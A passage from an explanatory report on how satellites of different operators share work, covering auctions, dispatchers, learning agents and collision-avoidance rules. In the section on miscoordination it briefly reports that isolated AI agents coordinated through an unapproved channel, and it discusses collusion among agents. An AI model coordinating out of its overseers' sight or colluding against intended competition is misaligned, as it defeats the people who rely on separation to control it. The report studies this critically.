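After the first exchange, satellite 1 keeps the fire and satellite 3 keeps the flood. Satellite 2 loses the fire and has to release the volcano too. It bids for the volcano again, now at 7, because it no longer has to turn its camera away from the fire first. No satellite has claimed the harbor yet, so satellites 1 and 3 both bid for it in the second round, and satellite 3 wins with a bid of 4 against 3. A third round changes nothing, and the final plan is worth 30, the highest total possible.

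The auction doesn't always find the best division of the work. Suppose two satellites can take one picture each. The first would earn 10 for the fire and 9 for the flood, and the second would earn 9 for the fire and 2 for the flood. The first wins the fire and the second gets the flood, for a total of 12. Swapping the tasks would raise the total to 18, but the first satellite would have to give up a task it had won. Guillet and colleagues therefore claim that their auction always reaches an agreed division of the work, but not that it reaches the best one.

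An experiment with central planning gives some idea of how much exchanging tasks can matter. In the same proceedings, Barrault and colleagues simulated four satellites on one orbit with 300 targets between them, in 72 combinations of target layout and cloud cover. A computer first assigned each target to one satellite, then improved each satellite's schedule separately. With their best method, the typical result at that stage was about 5% below the best known total. When the computer could also move targets between satellites and add some it had initially left out, the typical shortfall dropped to 0.7%. The simulation had a single objective, and no messages could get lost.

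Auctions also take more computation as the group grows, because every satellite bids on every task it can do. To reduce this, Guillet and colleagues had teams bid first, each through a representative, and then held a second auction within the winning team. They tested this on nine simulated robots exploring a planet's surface, divided into two teams that each had their own zone and shared a third. The number of bids to calculate fell by 42% to 62% compared with an ordinary auction, but the robots traveled 1% to 26% farther, because a robot could not take a task in the other team's zone even if it was closest. Satellite operators that reserve certain areas or customers for themselves would probably lose efficiency in a similar way, although the two teams in this test were working toward a common goal.

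### When a message is lost or late

In the example with three satellites, suppose satellite 3's bid of 4 for the harbor doesn't reach satellite 1 before they fly over it. Satellite 1 still lists its own bid of 3 as the highest, so both photograph the harbor. The mission gets a duplicate photo, and satellite 1 wastes power and time.

A late message can also leave a task undone. Suppose the auction ends normally and satellite 3 then finds its memory full. It drops the harbor and sends a message to reopen the bidding, but satellite 1 receives this only after passing the target. Satellite 1 skips the harbor because its records still show a higher bid than its own. In both cases, every satellite follows the rules using the information it has.

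Repeating messages solves part of the problem. In Bonnet and Tessier's design, a satellite keeps an item on its list to send until the receiver acknowledges it. If the acknowledgment is lost, the satellite only has to send the item again. But repetition doesn't help when two satellites can't communicate, directly or through others, before one of them reaches the target.

Bonnet and Tessier measured what communication is worth by simulating three satellites with different amounts of it. These are the results for the harder of their two scenarios, with 74 requests, many of which no single satellite could combine:

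| What the satellites exchanged | Requests photographed | Duplicate pictures | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Requests only | 55 | 27 | 836 |
| Requests and intentions, with rules for overlaps (three settings) | 43 to 53 | 21 to 28 | 1,908 to 1,960 |
| Nothing, but with a central plan made in advance | 59 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the benefit came from the satellites telling each other which requests existed and which were done. When they also exchanged intentions and applied the rules for overlaps, they completed fewer requests, although these had a slightly higher average priority and the pictures were taken closer to the preferred times. The number of messages more than doubled, although Bonnet and Tessier write that the rules need almost no additional ones. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance, but the large gap between no communication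 and some communication is more convincing.

A lost message would matter more if two satellites used an auction to decide which should move to avoid a collision, because both might move or both might stay on course.

### Bidders with different owners

The auction works because a bid of 4 represents the same value on every satellite. Guillet and colleagues warn that, even for robots on the same side, their two-stage version works properly only if the bids of teams and individuals are of comparable size. Different operators may not have a common unit, since one counts revenue and another scientific value. Their bids also depend on private information that other bidders can't check, such as how much memory is free or which customers are already waiting.

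This lets operators misreport. Suppose the three satellites in the example have different owners, each of whom keeps the value of its own pictures. A picture of the volcano would be worth only 1 to satellite 1 as its second picture, but its operator bids 8. Satellite 2 drops out at 7 and can't win another task. The first operator gains 1, the second loses 7, and the total falls from 30 to 24.

Economists' standard remedy is to make the winner pay the next-highest bid. Satellite 1's operator would then pay 7 for a picture worth 1, so it would do better to bid honestly. But this rule guarantees honest bids only when a single task is for sale. When each satellite can win several tasks that affect one another's value, the payments that ensure honest bids are harder to calculate. The operators also need someone they trust to collect the money, and two of them could still agree to keep their bids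 low.

An operator can also understate what its satellites can do, to keep capacity free for its own customers while still using the capacity of others. Some reluctance to share information is reasonable, however, because details of free capacity can show competitors how much business an operator has. But cooperation might require some disclosure. In *Standards and Schematics for Intelligent Extensible Mission Architectures in Space*, Gizzi, Gibson and colleagues propose that satellites of different organizations exchange lists of their current state, the actions open to them and the constraints on those actions. In their example, a satellite that has spotted a suspicious cloud but can't reach the ground asks another with a heat-sensing camera to look at the same place and send down the result. A satellite can share only what the other asks about, which would help its operator keep some information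 private. The basic format has no field that would let the receiver check whether the lists are true.

Even honest bidders may disagree about what is fair. Suppose a federation has room for four pictures, and one operator has four requests worth 10 each while another has four worth 6 each. Taking all four of the first operator's pictures gives the highest total, 40, but leaves the second operator with nothing and little reason to stay. Taking two from each gives 32, and taking three from the first and one from the second gives 36. The federation could adjust the balance between efficiency and fairness gradually by keeping a separate queue for each operator and deciding how often to serve each one. Krigman, Grinshpoun and Dery, also in the workshop proceedings, propose a queue-based approach to fine-tuning this trade-off when satellites divide the scheduling among themselves.

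The federation would still have to agree on what to count. Giving each operator an equal number of pictures favors those with few satellites, while dividing pictures in proportion to capacity favors those with many. If the queues count requests, an operator can gain by splitting one large request into several small ones.

### Federated observation without bidding

*Going Beyond Mono-Mission Earth Observation* (Farges, Perotto and colleagues, 2024), by a team from Airbus and the French aerospace research agency ONERA, proposes a single dispatcher for a federation of Earth observation missions. At present, a client who needs pictures of a large area has to ask each mission separately. The dispatcher would receive all requests, divide the area among the missions and deliver the combined result. The team considered using auctions but decided against them.

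Farges and colleagues first discuss letting the missions accept or refuse parts of an area. This could keep clients waiting too long, because calculating how one more observation would affect a mission's schedule takes a lot of computation. An auction would need fewer exchanges, but someone would have to develop a bidding system for every mission. They therefore have the dispatcher assign tasks directly, using the information it has about each mission's capacity and workload.

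This prevents false bids, but the dispatcher has to rely on estimates instead. These are least reliable for outside missions, whose resources the dispatcher doesn't control. Each mission also keeps its own planner and may put an urgent request ahead of the federation's work. Clouds add to the uncertainty because they can ruin up to half of all pictures. Farges and colleagues suggest that the dispatcher learn from experience how each mission behaves and reassign tasks as results come in.

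De Lussy and colleagues describe a working demonstrator of this design, called DOMINO-E, in the 2026 workshop proceedings. The dispatcher divides the requested area into cells small enough to fit the different image grids of all the missions. It makes a first assignment quickly, then repeatedly removes part of it and reassigns that part to look for an improvement. It prioritizes finishing early, then grouping neighboring images and avoiding photographing the same ground twice. Language models help clients phrase their requests in a chat window, but ordinary optimization software assigns the work.

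In the main demonstration, a client asked for pictures of a flood-prone area in Sichuan, China. The dispatcher split the work between simulated versions of two constellations, CO3D and Pléiades Neo. It later moved some tasks from Pléiades Neo to CO3D to finish sooner, and the software adjusted its ground-station bookings to match. By the end of the simulated period, the satellites had covered about 20% of the area.

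A second test used a region of 72,000 square kilometers in southern France. In ten simulated days, the satellites covered 33% of it with a fixed assignment and 55% with regular reassignment. The more elaborate search reduced the unnecessary area in the assignments from about 50% of the target to 20%, but the satellites covered only 26% of the region in ten days. This comparison is loose because the search ran in a busier version of the scenario. The dispatcher also knew how each mission would divide up its area, information that might not be available in a federation of competitors.

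De Lussy and colleagues tested missions with separate planners, but not operators with separate goals. The missions were simulators working on the dispatcher's tasks, and the dispatcher's aims don't include dividing work or income fairly between them.

The federation does have to deal with separate interests on the ground, where it rents antenna time from companies that also serve other customers and may refuse a booking. The satellites could get only 64% of the high-speed downlink time they needed from the missions' own stations, but got all of it when they also used rented stations. To allow for refusals, the planner can estimate the chance that a company will accept each booking and reserve some extra time. In numerical tests, this reduced the shortfall in contact time from 10% to 6%.

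### A constellation that loses its ground stations

A dispatcher on the ground is little help to satellites that can't reach it. Large constellations also have to schedule continually, because new requests arrive while the satellites are still working on earlier ones. Zilberstein and Chien address this kind of allocation in the workshop proceedings. Reynolds, Cahoy and de Weck test a fallback for when most of the constellation and its ground stations have failed.

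Their method borrows from mean field games, a branch of game theory for very large groups. Instead of reasoning about hundreds of other satellites one by one, each satellite responds to a summary of the whole situation. The summary is a map that gives every region a score:

Φ = γ₁ρ + γ₂ξ + γ₃δ + γ₄ψ

Here ρ measures the backlog of tasks in the region, ξ the shortage of satellites that can serve it, δ the average priority of its tasks, and ψ how well satellites have served it recently. The weights γ are fixed. A high score makes tasks in that region more attractive, but doesn't assign them to any satellite. Each satellite uses the latest copy of the map it has received and rules out tasks for which it lacks the time, battery power or storage. It then plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again a minute later. All satellites follow the same map toward one shared objective,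 so they aren't rivals in a game, despite the name.

The simulation lasted 4.8 hours and covered the southeastern United States. It began with 500 satellites in low, medium and high orbits, six ground stations and 656 tasks, and added three tasks a minute. After 96 minutes, a solar storm disabled 354 satellites and four ground stations. Eleven minutes later, a hurricane produced 101 urgent tasks along Florida's Atlantic coast. The remaining 146 satellites took on all of them within the same minute and completed them on time, in an average of 14 minutes.

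Over the whole run, the constellation completed 1,508 of 1,618 tasks (93%), including 860 before the storm. The surviving satellites completed 648 (85%) of the 758 tasks that were unfinished or still to come when the storm began. The other 110 were assigned or in progress when the simulation ended, and none had missed its deadline.

The constellation completed 9 tasks a minute before the storm and 3.4 afterward. Reynolds and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of satellites, but much of it follows from the design of the test. The constellation started with a large backlog, whereas after the storm there were only about four tasks a minute to do. The surviving satellites were probably not close to their limit, so the test doesn't show which tasks they would have dropped if they had been.

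This was also a single run with no other method for comparison, and a simple rule such as "take the most urgent task you can reach" might have done as well. The simulation includes a safeguard for when two satellites claim the same task in the same minute. In orbit, the satellites would have to exchange messages to settle such claims, and some of those messages might not get through after a storm like this one.

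## Experiments with learning agents and language-model agents

Satellites can divide work using auctions and planners, which follow steps that engineers wrote in advance. Engineers can also let software learn by trial and error, specifying only a numerical reward for good results. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, called agents, learn this way in a shared environment. Researchers have tried this on simulated satellites, and others have studied agents built on large language models, mostly in games. Neither kind of software steers most of the autonomous satellites now in orbit.

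### How agents learn together

At each step of training, an agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. Training changes its policy, usually a neural network, to increase the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less. A widely used training method, proximal policy optimization, makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, but limits how far the policy can change in one update.

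Learning is harder when the other agents are learning too. Suppose two satellites can each photograph a fire or a flood, and both start with the fire. Each learns that a picture of the flood would add more to the mission than a second picture of the fire, so both switch to the flood. Each then learns that a picture of the fire would now add more, because the other satellite has switched too. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this shifting environment as the main problem with agents that learn independently.

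Agents also see only part of the situation. A satellite that doesn't know what the others have just photographed can't tell whether its reward was low because it chose badly or because another satellite had already photographed the target. Even with full information, it is unclear how much each agent contributed to a joint result. If ten satellites share one reward and nine of them do well, the tenth also gets a high reward and will tend to repeat whatever it did, even if that didn't help.

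A common remedy is to train the agents together but let them act separately. During training, a second network, called a critic, uses information from all the agents to estimate how well they are doing. After training, each agent needs only its own policy and whatever it can observe or receive from others. Sun and colleagues also mention agents that share a single policy and agents that learn what information to send one another.

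These remedies suit one operator with many satellites. To use them, two competitors would have to train their software together, which would show each how the other's satellites behave. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that agents working for different owners may not have trained together, so they have to rely on experience with other partners.

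### How the reward changes the best choice

The choice of reward matters as much as the training method. Let v be the value of the pictures one satellite has taken, and V the total value of all the different targets that the group has photographed. Three possible rewards are then

individual reward = v

team reward = V

mixed reward = cV + (1 − c)v

where c is a number between 0 and 1. Take again the fire worth 10 points and the flood worth 6. If satellite B photographs the fire, satellite A earns the following:

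| A's action | Individual reward | Team reward | Mixed reward, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the fire too | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Photograph the flood | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With the individual reward, A duplicates B's picture of the fire. A's best choice is to photograph the flood with the team reward, or with the mixed reward if c is greater than 0.4.

The team reward matches the mission's goal exactly, but A earns 10 from it even when it does nothing. That makes it harder for A to learn that its own pictures matter, especially in a large group. Under the mixed reward, an idle satellite earns only 5, but the satellites have partly separate goals. If they split up, the one that photographs the fire earns 13 and the other 11, so each would prefer to photograph the fire. With the team reward, both earn 16 whichever one photographs it.

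An automated planner that maximizes one of these rewards would make the same choice as a well-trained policy, so operators that run engineered software instead of learned policies must also decide what each satellite should maximize.

### Learned policies in simulated orbits

In *Simulation Based Reward Function Validation for Multi-Agent On Orbit Inspection*, Quinn, Gopu and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated spacecraft to photograph a satellite from about 100 meters away, so that other software could build a three-dimensional model from the pictures. They used a mixed reward with c = 0.5. A picture earned the most if the distance and lighting were right and no other picture showed the target from a similar angle.

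Two pictures from nearly the same angle reduced each other's value. If one spacecraft had taken a perfect picture, worth 1, and a second took another perfect one from 3 degrees away, each would be worth about 0.27 by the study's formula. The second spacecraft would add 0.27 to its own score but lower the group's total by 0.46. It would therefore take the picture if rewarded individually, but would lose about 0.1 under the mixed reward. Quinn and colleagues report that the mixture was essential for preventing laziness while encouraging teamwork, but they give no results for other values of c.

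Goals also diverged inside each spacecraft, because two agents controlled it. An upper-level agent chose where to go, when to take a picture and when to end the inspection. A lower-level agent fired the thrusters. It was penalized for using fuel, for being far from the chosen point, and for coming within 25 meters of the target or another spacecraft. If the upper-level agent had been rewarded only for pictures, it would have had reason to order quick trips to distant points, which the lower-level agent could make only by burning fuel. Quinn and colleagues therefore penalized the upper-level agent for fuel use as well, and gave the lower-level agent the same reward for pictures.

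Training was difficult. Early on, the agents often did nothing, or left the area, which ended the run before they collected more penalties. The researchers had to start with a fuel penalty near zero and a bonus for staying nearby, then raise the penalty slowly. The final behavior depended heavily on the penalty's weight. At a weight of 3, the spacecraft repeatedly crossed areas they had already covered; at 4, they followed efficient paths; and slightly above 4, they drifted between pictures without steering. The finished models of the target still had gaps. Quinn and colleagues conclude that the method needs more work before anyone uses it in space, and suggest that a conventional controller could replace the lower-level agent.

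*Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (Dolan, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer figures on how much the reward matters. The study simulated 3 to 10 satellites that each had to reach an assigned position without hitting anything. The satellites acted at different intervals, and two could exchange messages only if they were near each other and acting at the same moment. A central critic guided the training.

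With three satellites, the researchers compared four ways of rewarding a satellite for reaching its goal. In the first three methods, every satellite's reward counted toward a common total.

| Reward for reaching the goal | Collisions per satellite in each run | Runs in which all satellites arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points for every step spent there | 4.7 | 16% |
| 5 points on arrival, then 0.5 per step | 1.6 | 45% |
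| 5 points on arrival only | 1.21 | 41% |
| 5 points on arrival only, with rewards shared among the satellites acting at that moment | 0.45 | 97% |

The task was the same in every case. With the first reward, a satellite that had already arrived kept earning points for the whole group, which masked the penalties for collisions elsewhere. The last reward went only to satellites whose actions could have contributed at that step, so each could better learn which of its actions had helped.

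Dolan and colleagues also compared their method with six others. With three satellites, it used 10% of the possible messages, about half as many as the two closest competitors, which reached the goals in every run. The results were less favorable with ten satellites:

| Method, ten satellites | Share of possible messages used | Collisions per satellite in each run | Runs in which all satellites arrived |
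|---|---|---|---|
| Dolan and colleagues' method | 5% | 6.38 | 86% |
| Actor-Attention-Critic | 8% | 4.2 | 100% |
| asyncMAPPO | 15% | 25.68 | 100% |

Sending fewer messages reduced performance here, since satellites using Actor-Attention-Critic arrived more reliably and with fewer collisions. Arrival rates also overstate success, because the simulated satellites could collide and carry on. In orbit, even 0.45 collisions per satellite would be disastrous. A low collision count doesn't show that a method works either, because some of the other methods caused few collisions by barely moving their satellites.

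Stephenson, Mantovani and colleagues (2025) used a simpler approach that avoids joint training. In *Quantifying the Optimality of a Distributed RL-Based Autonomous Earth-Observing Constellation*, they trained a policy on a single simulated imaging satellite and then copied it to four satellites. Training took about a day on one computer and covered 10 to 15 years of simulated flight. At each decision, the policy selects one of the next 32 open requests to photograph.

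To make the copies cooperate, Stephenson and colleagues had each satellite announce the request it chose. The others take that request off their lists and choose from what remains. The request becomes available again only if the satellite misses its chance. The policy doesn't need to account for other satellites, because their choices only shorten its list, as if a customer had withdrawn a request. This also keeps the environment from shifting during training, because no other satellite is learning.

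The researchers compared the results with those of an optimizer that planned for all four satellites at once and had two hours to find a solution. The optimizer also calculated an upper bound on the total any plan could achieve. In the main tests, the satellites flew in a line along the orbit, 0.1, 1 or 10 degrees apart (roughly 12, 120 or 1,200 kilometers).

- With up to 5,000 requests spread evenly over Earth, the learned policy did as well as the optimizer.
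- With more requests than that, it beat the optimizer's two-hour solution and stayed within 90% of the upper bound. In 3 of 15 cases with 10,000 requests, the optimizer found no reasonable plan at all.
- With requests concentrated in cities, it achieved at least 90% of the two-hour solution and 77% of the upper bound.

In a different arrangement, with two satellites in each of two orbits, the policy still achieved more than 75% of the two-hour solution in the hardest cases. The policy runs in less than a hundredth of a second, so a satellite can respond immediately to new requests.

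These are the strongest results of the three studies, but all four satellites had one joint goal. When requests were few and the satellites far apart, the one in front took most of the valuable pictures. The total was still close to the best possible, so a single operator would have no reason to mind, but if each satellite had a different owner, the owners of the three behind would probably object. An owner could also announce a request just to keep others away from it. Each satellite can reserve only one request at a time, which limits this tactic, but the method has no other protection against false announcements.

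### A language-model agent assesses a piece of debris

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator and a reward for each kind of task, whereas a language-model agent can in principle attempt a new task from a written description. Opitz and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested whether such agents could assess a collision risk without ready-made software for the purpose. Their paper appears in the workshop proceedings edited by Zilberstein and colleagues.

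One agent planned the steps, a second carried them out, and a third wrote short programs when the second requested them. Opitz and colleagues chose language models with at most about 30 billion parameters for these agents because a spacecraft has limited computing power and may not be able to reach a larger model on Earth.

The system received two position measurements for a satellite and two for a piece of debris. It wrote programs to inspect the data files, extract the positions, compute both paths and find the closest approach. The last program failed at first, and the coding agent repaired it. The system then correctly found a minimum distance of 21.38 units after 11.43 units of time. Language models asked to work out the answer without writing programs often gave only approximate results.

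This is a small part of collision avoidance. The program assumed that both objects move in straight lines, which is a fair approximation in orbit only for a matter of seconds. It did not estimate the probability of collision, and the system did not have to choose a maneuver. All three agents worked for the same satellite, and the other object was debris, which has no goals. The experiment therefore doesn't test separate goals or show how two such systems would behave if each controlled a satellite and preferred that the other one move.

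An operator can study a neighbor's fixed rule in advance, but this system wrote its program only after the debris appeared, which suggests that such systems may be hard to predict. The system checked that each program would run and would not load unsafe software. Opitz and colleagues call these safeguards minimal and acknowledge that self-written programs could contain subtle errors or have unintended effects.

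### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Researchers outside the space industry have studied more directly what happens when AI agents have different goals. Hammond and colleagues classify failures by how the agents' goals relate. They define miscoordination as a failure among agents with the same goal. They define conflict as a failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap, which covers any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. They define collusion as cooperation where people wanted competition, for example between sellers who keep prices high.

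"Conflict" is broader here than in everyday speech. It would include two operators on good terms who never form a federation that would benefit both. Two satellites that steer into each other can still count as miscoordination, because Hammond and colleagues also use that term when goals are nearly the same. Their example is two self-driving cars, which would both lose far more in a crash than either could gain by getting slightly ahead.

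An experiment in the same report shows how capable agents can miscoordinate. The researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A third model described traffic scenes to both. Each convention is sensible on its own, but mixing them blocked the road. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations after the training, up from 2 of 40 before it.

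GPT-3.5 is an old model, but a newer one that followed its rule more reliably would fail in the same way, as would engineered software. If two operators' satellites always avoid a collision by climbing, they may end up at the higher altitude together. Neither operator would notice the problem by testing only its own satellites.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, except where they lack the time or a channel to do so. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse because the agents' own goals lead away from the outcome people want. For example, a satellite that plans better can find more ways to make a neighboring satellite do all the maneuvering.

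Collusion among satellites is mainly a concern in markets, such as those for images or downlink time, where customers rely on sellers to compete. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated through an unapproved channel, so keeping agents apart may not be enough to prevent unwanted cooperation.

### Agents that share a limited resource

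Satellite operators can overuse the downlink time, radio spectrum and orbital space they share. Experiments with invented resources give some idea of how language-model agents might treat these real ones, but the results so far conflict.

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of people and groups of language-model agents harvested apples from a shared supply that grew back, and the researchers disrupted the supply with varying severity. People usually finished with apples left, whether or not they could communicate, while the language-model groups tended to use up the supply within 250 steps. The researchers then made the game four times as long and slowed the regrowth. They tested only people in this version because the language-model groups had already failed the easier one. The people coped well with almost every disruption.

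Other groups of language-model agents have done no better. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies agents that draw on a shared energy supply, cites an earlier test called GovSim in which most groups failed to preserve a renewable resource. Its own design compares the agents with a planner that makes decisions for everyone, to check whether the group could have sustained the supply at all, and with users who each look after themselves. Without such comparisons, an observer can't tell whether a group collapsed because its agents chose badly or because there was never enough for everyone.

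In a different game, players cooperated too much. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six players each start with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool doesn't reach 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p. This game resembles the debris models with a tipping point. If each player pays 2 per round, the group just reaches the target and everyone keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player expects to keep 40 × (1 − p), which is 4 when p is 0.9 but 36 when p is 0.1. Paying makes sense only if the catastrophe is likely enough and the others will pay their share.

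Language-model agents then played with scripted partners whose behavior made every contribution a loss, so the best response was to contribute nothing. For example, if the other five never contribute, the sixth can raise the pool to 40 at most, which is too little to save the group. Every model contributed anyway, and two continued even after the outcome was certain. An agent that contributes regardless of what others do is easy to exploit.

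More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to more cooperation either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models trained to reason before they answer became free-riders in public goods games, which pose the same problem as paying for debris removal. An operator therefore couldn't take a model's cooperation in one game as evidence that it would share an antenna fairly, or that a newer version would behave the same way. The operator would need to test the model on the actual resource, with partners that cooperate, partners that don't, and partners that switch between the two.

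### How far the results carry over to orbit

Satellites usually have more time to coordinate than drivers do, because most conjunctions come with days of warning. An agent that says which way it intends to move could avoid the failure in the driving experiment, provided the other agent receives the message and keeps to its own plan.

But slow motion makes learning harder. In the simplified equations of relative motion that both Quinn and colleagues and Dolan and colleagues used, a small push along the orbit gradually moves a satellite away from where it would have been. After time t, the average shift is about 3 × Δv × t, where Δv is the change in speed. A push of 1 centimeter per second shifts the satellite by about 2.6 kilometers in a day. Early maneuvers therefore need little fuel, but the agent finds out only much later whether one was a good idea.

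The discount factor can make an agent almost ignore consequences delayed this long. If an agent acted every ten seconds, as in the inspection study, with a discount factor of 0.99, as in the navigation study, a collision one 90-minute orbit later would count only 0.4% as much as an immediate one. A collision five days later would count for practically nothing. Longer steps reduce the problem. In the simulation by Stephenson and colleagues, a step lasts until a satellite takes its picture or loses the opportunity. A policy for avoiding collisions would probably need similar steps.

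Wang describes links between satellites as intermittent, with varying delays, but often predictable enough for operators to schedule. Dolan and colleagues' agents learned to manage with few messages, but each acted at a fixed interval throughout a run. Stephenson and colleagues assumed that satellites could always share their choices, though they cite earlier work in which communication within local groups was enough for a similar method. Both studies concern satellites with compatible equipment. Satellites of different operators may have no direct link even when they pass close together, and would then have to communicate through their control centers.

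The resource experiments fit some parts of spaceflight better than others. Apples grow back, and so, in a sense, does downlink time, because a crowded antenna is free again later. A group that needs several collapses to learn restraint could therefore still learn to manage an antenna. It couldn't manage an orbit this way, because spent fuel doesn't come back and debris at high altitudes can stay in orbit for a very long time.

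The inspection study's sensitivity to the fuel penalty also suggests that satellites' behavior would be hard to predict. Two operators could use the same training method with slightly different fuel penalties and end up with satellites that respond very differently to the same situation. Each operator would also have reason to keep its penalty private, since another operator who knew it could work out how long to wait for the satellite to move first.

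Agents can crash harmlessly in a simulator, but collisions in orbit are irreversible, so operators need much stronger evidence that they will be rare. Dolan and colleagues evaluated their policies over 100 runs. Even 100 runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3% per run. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a collision. That is feasible in simulation, but the result would hold only for the situations and partners simulated, which might not include a neighbor with different software.

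Most of these experiments leave out hardware failures that can occur in space. Wang notes that radiation can flip bits in a computer's memory and corrupt a result without any visible error. A policy that passed every test on the ground could still issue a wrong command as a result, which is one reason to put a safety filter between a learned controller and the thrusters.

Wang also recommends that operators introduce new versions of learned software in stages and remain able to revert to the old one. This also matters to other operators whose satellites share the orbit, because when one operator updates its policy, the environment changes for everyone whose software adapted to the old version. The same kind of change makes it hard to train agents together, but in orbit the other operators may not know that anything has changed.

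## Simulated rules for which satellite gives way

If two operators follow the same rule about which satellite moves, neither needs to know how the other's software works. Operators have not agreed on such a rule, but several groups have proposed one, and researchers have simulated the proposals' effects. The simulated satellites follow fixed rules written by engineers and do not learn from experience.

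### Four rules and one pair of satellites

In the Space Safety Coalition's *Best Practices for the Sustainability of Space Operations* (2024), satellite operators and other space companies suggest that when two satellites might collide, the more maneuverable one should move. They divide satellites into those that can't maneuver, those that can barely change their orbits, those that people steer, those that avoid collisions automatically, and those with a crew. An automated satellite moves for one that people steer, and both move for one that can barely change its orbit. Crewed spacecraft normally move, because their operators want to keep control of the situation.

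Another rule depends on which satellite will be higher at the closest approach. That satellite speeds up and rises further, while the lower one slows down and sinks. In *Exploring the Impact of Compliance with Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues write that engineers designed this rule with the Iridium communications constellation in mind. They compare it with the coalition's rule and with an equal split, in which each satellite makes half of the maneuver. Under a fourth rule, the lighter satellite moves because it needs less fuel for the same change of speed.

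Suppose satellite A weighs 150 kilograms and takes pictures, and people decide on its maneuvers. Satellite B weighs 300 kilograms, belongs to an internet constellation and avoids collisions automatically. Both are in their working orbits, and A will pass slightly above B.

| Rule | Satellite A | Satellite B |
|---|---|---|
| More maneuverable satellite moves | Holds course | Moves |
| Geometry decides | Speeds up | Slows down |
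| Equal split | Makes half of the maneuver | Makes the other half |
| Lighter satellite moves | Moves | Holds course |

The answer can also change if A is still climbing to its working orbit. Under the coalition's rule, B would still move, because a satellite in transit has to yield only to satellites in its own category. Under the AIAA practices, B's operator would have more say, so A might have to move.

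Dickey (2023), a policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, points out that the maneuverability rule gives operators a reason to understate what their satellites can do. The coalition tries to prevent this by defining "minimally maneuverable" narrowly. The rule also gives more work to any operator that automates its satellites.

The geometric rule depends on both operators agreeing which satellite is higher. Suppose A will pass 50 meters above B, and each operator estimates the height difference with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 100 meters. The operators will then disagree about 43% of the time. When they do, both satellites speed up or both slow down, so they may still arrive at the crossing point together. Operators can avoid this by using the same tracking data. An equal split needs similar agreement, because one satellite has to rise and the other sink.

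### Who does the moving

In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues simulated a year of traffic among 5,824 working satellites in low Earth orbit, starting from their positions in January 2023. They used VESTA, a Georgia Tech tool that moves every satellite forward in small steps and checks for close approaches up to three days ahead. If the probability of collision exceeded 1 in 100,000, the satellite selected under the rule maneuvered a day before the encounter and later returned to its place.

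The researchers assumed that every satellite could maneuver and that every operator complied. They left out debris and conjunctions between satellites in the same large constellation. The table shows the number of maneuvers in the simulated year.

| Rule | University | Civil government | Military | Commercial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier satellite moves | 0 | 849 | 306 | 8,592 | 9,747 |
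| Lighter satellite moves | 207 | 1,122 | 364 | 8,023 | 9,716 |
| Military satellites move first | 17 | 788 | 576 | 8,153 | 9,534 |
| Commercial satellites move first | 10 | 144 | 15 | 9,999 | 10,168 |
| US satellites move | 205 | 1,178 | 389 | 8,033 | 9,805 |
| *Satellites in orbit* | *184* | *398* | *215* | *5,027* | *5,824* |

The total number of maneuvers changes little, because each conjunction leads to one maneuver whichever satellite makes it. The rules mainly change which satellites maneuver. Military satellites maneuvered 576 times when they had to move first, but only 15 times when commercial satellites had to. Commercial satellites made more than 80% of the maneuvers under every rule, as expected, since they made up 86% of the satellites.

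Borowitz and colleagues consider the lighter-satellite rule one of the fairest, since each group's share of the maneuvers is close to its share of the satellites. But they note that many university satellites have no thrusters. In reality, this rule would assign some of the 207 university maneuvers to satellites that can't make them.

The totals also depend on the strict threshold. When the lighter satellite moved, 8,436 of the 9,723 conjunctions had a collision probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Operators using the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have ignored these and maneuvered only about 1,300 times.

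The study also finds that the lighter-satellite rule uses less fuel overall than the heavier-satellite rule, but this result is less certain. Dividing the published totals by the number of maneuvers gives an average speed change for civil government satellites of 2.7 meters per second when the lighter satellite moves and 0.12 when the heavier one does. Such a large gap suggests that the two simulations modeled these satellites' engines differently.

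To study compliance, the researchers simulated one month in a much more crowded future. Their catalog had 67,626 objects, about 60,000 of them in five constellations: Starlink, OneWeb, Amazon's Kuiper (now Amazon Leo), China's Guowang and one proposed by the US company Astra. Some of these satellites may never be launched. Satellites again received warnings three days before an encounter, but began to maneuver two days before it.

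The maneuverability rule led to about one maneuver per conjunction, while the geometric rule and the equal split led to about two. In principle, an equal split doesn't need more fuel, since each satellite makes a smaller maneuver, but it interrupts the work of two satellites instead of one.

Under the maneuverability rule, satellites outside the five constellations rarely moved except to avoid one another. Starlink was responsible for moving in all 876 of its conjunctions with such satellites. But the researchers assumed that all large constellations would be automated, which put 95% of the satellites in the same category. If two automated satellites meet, the Space Safety Coalition says only that their operators should have an agreement in advance, which leaves open who moves when two large constellations meet.

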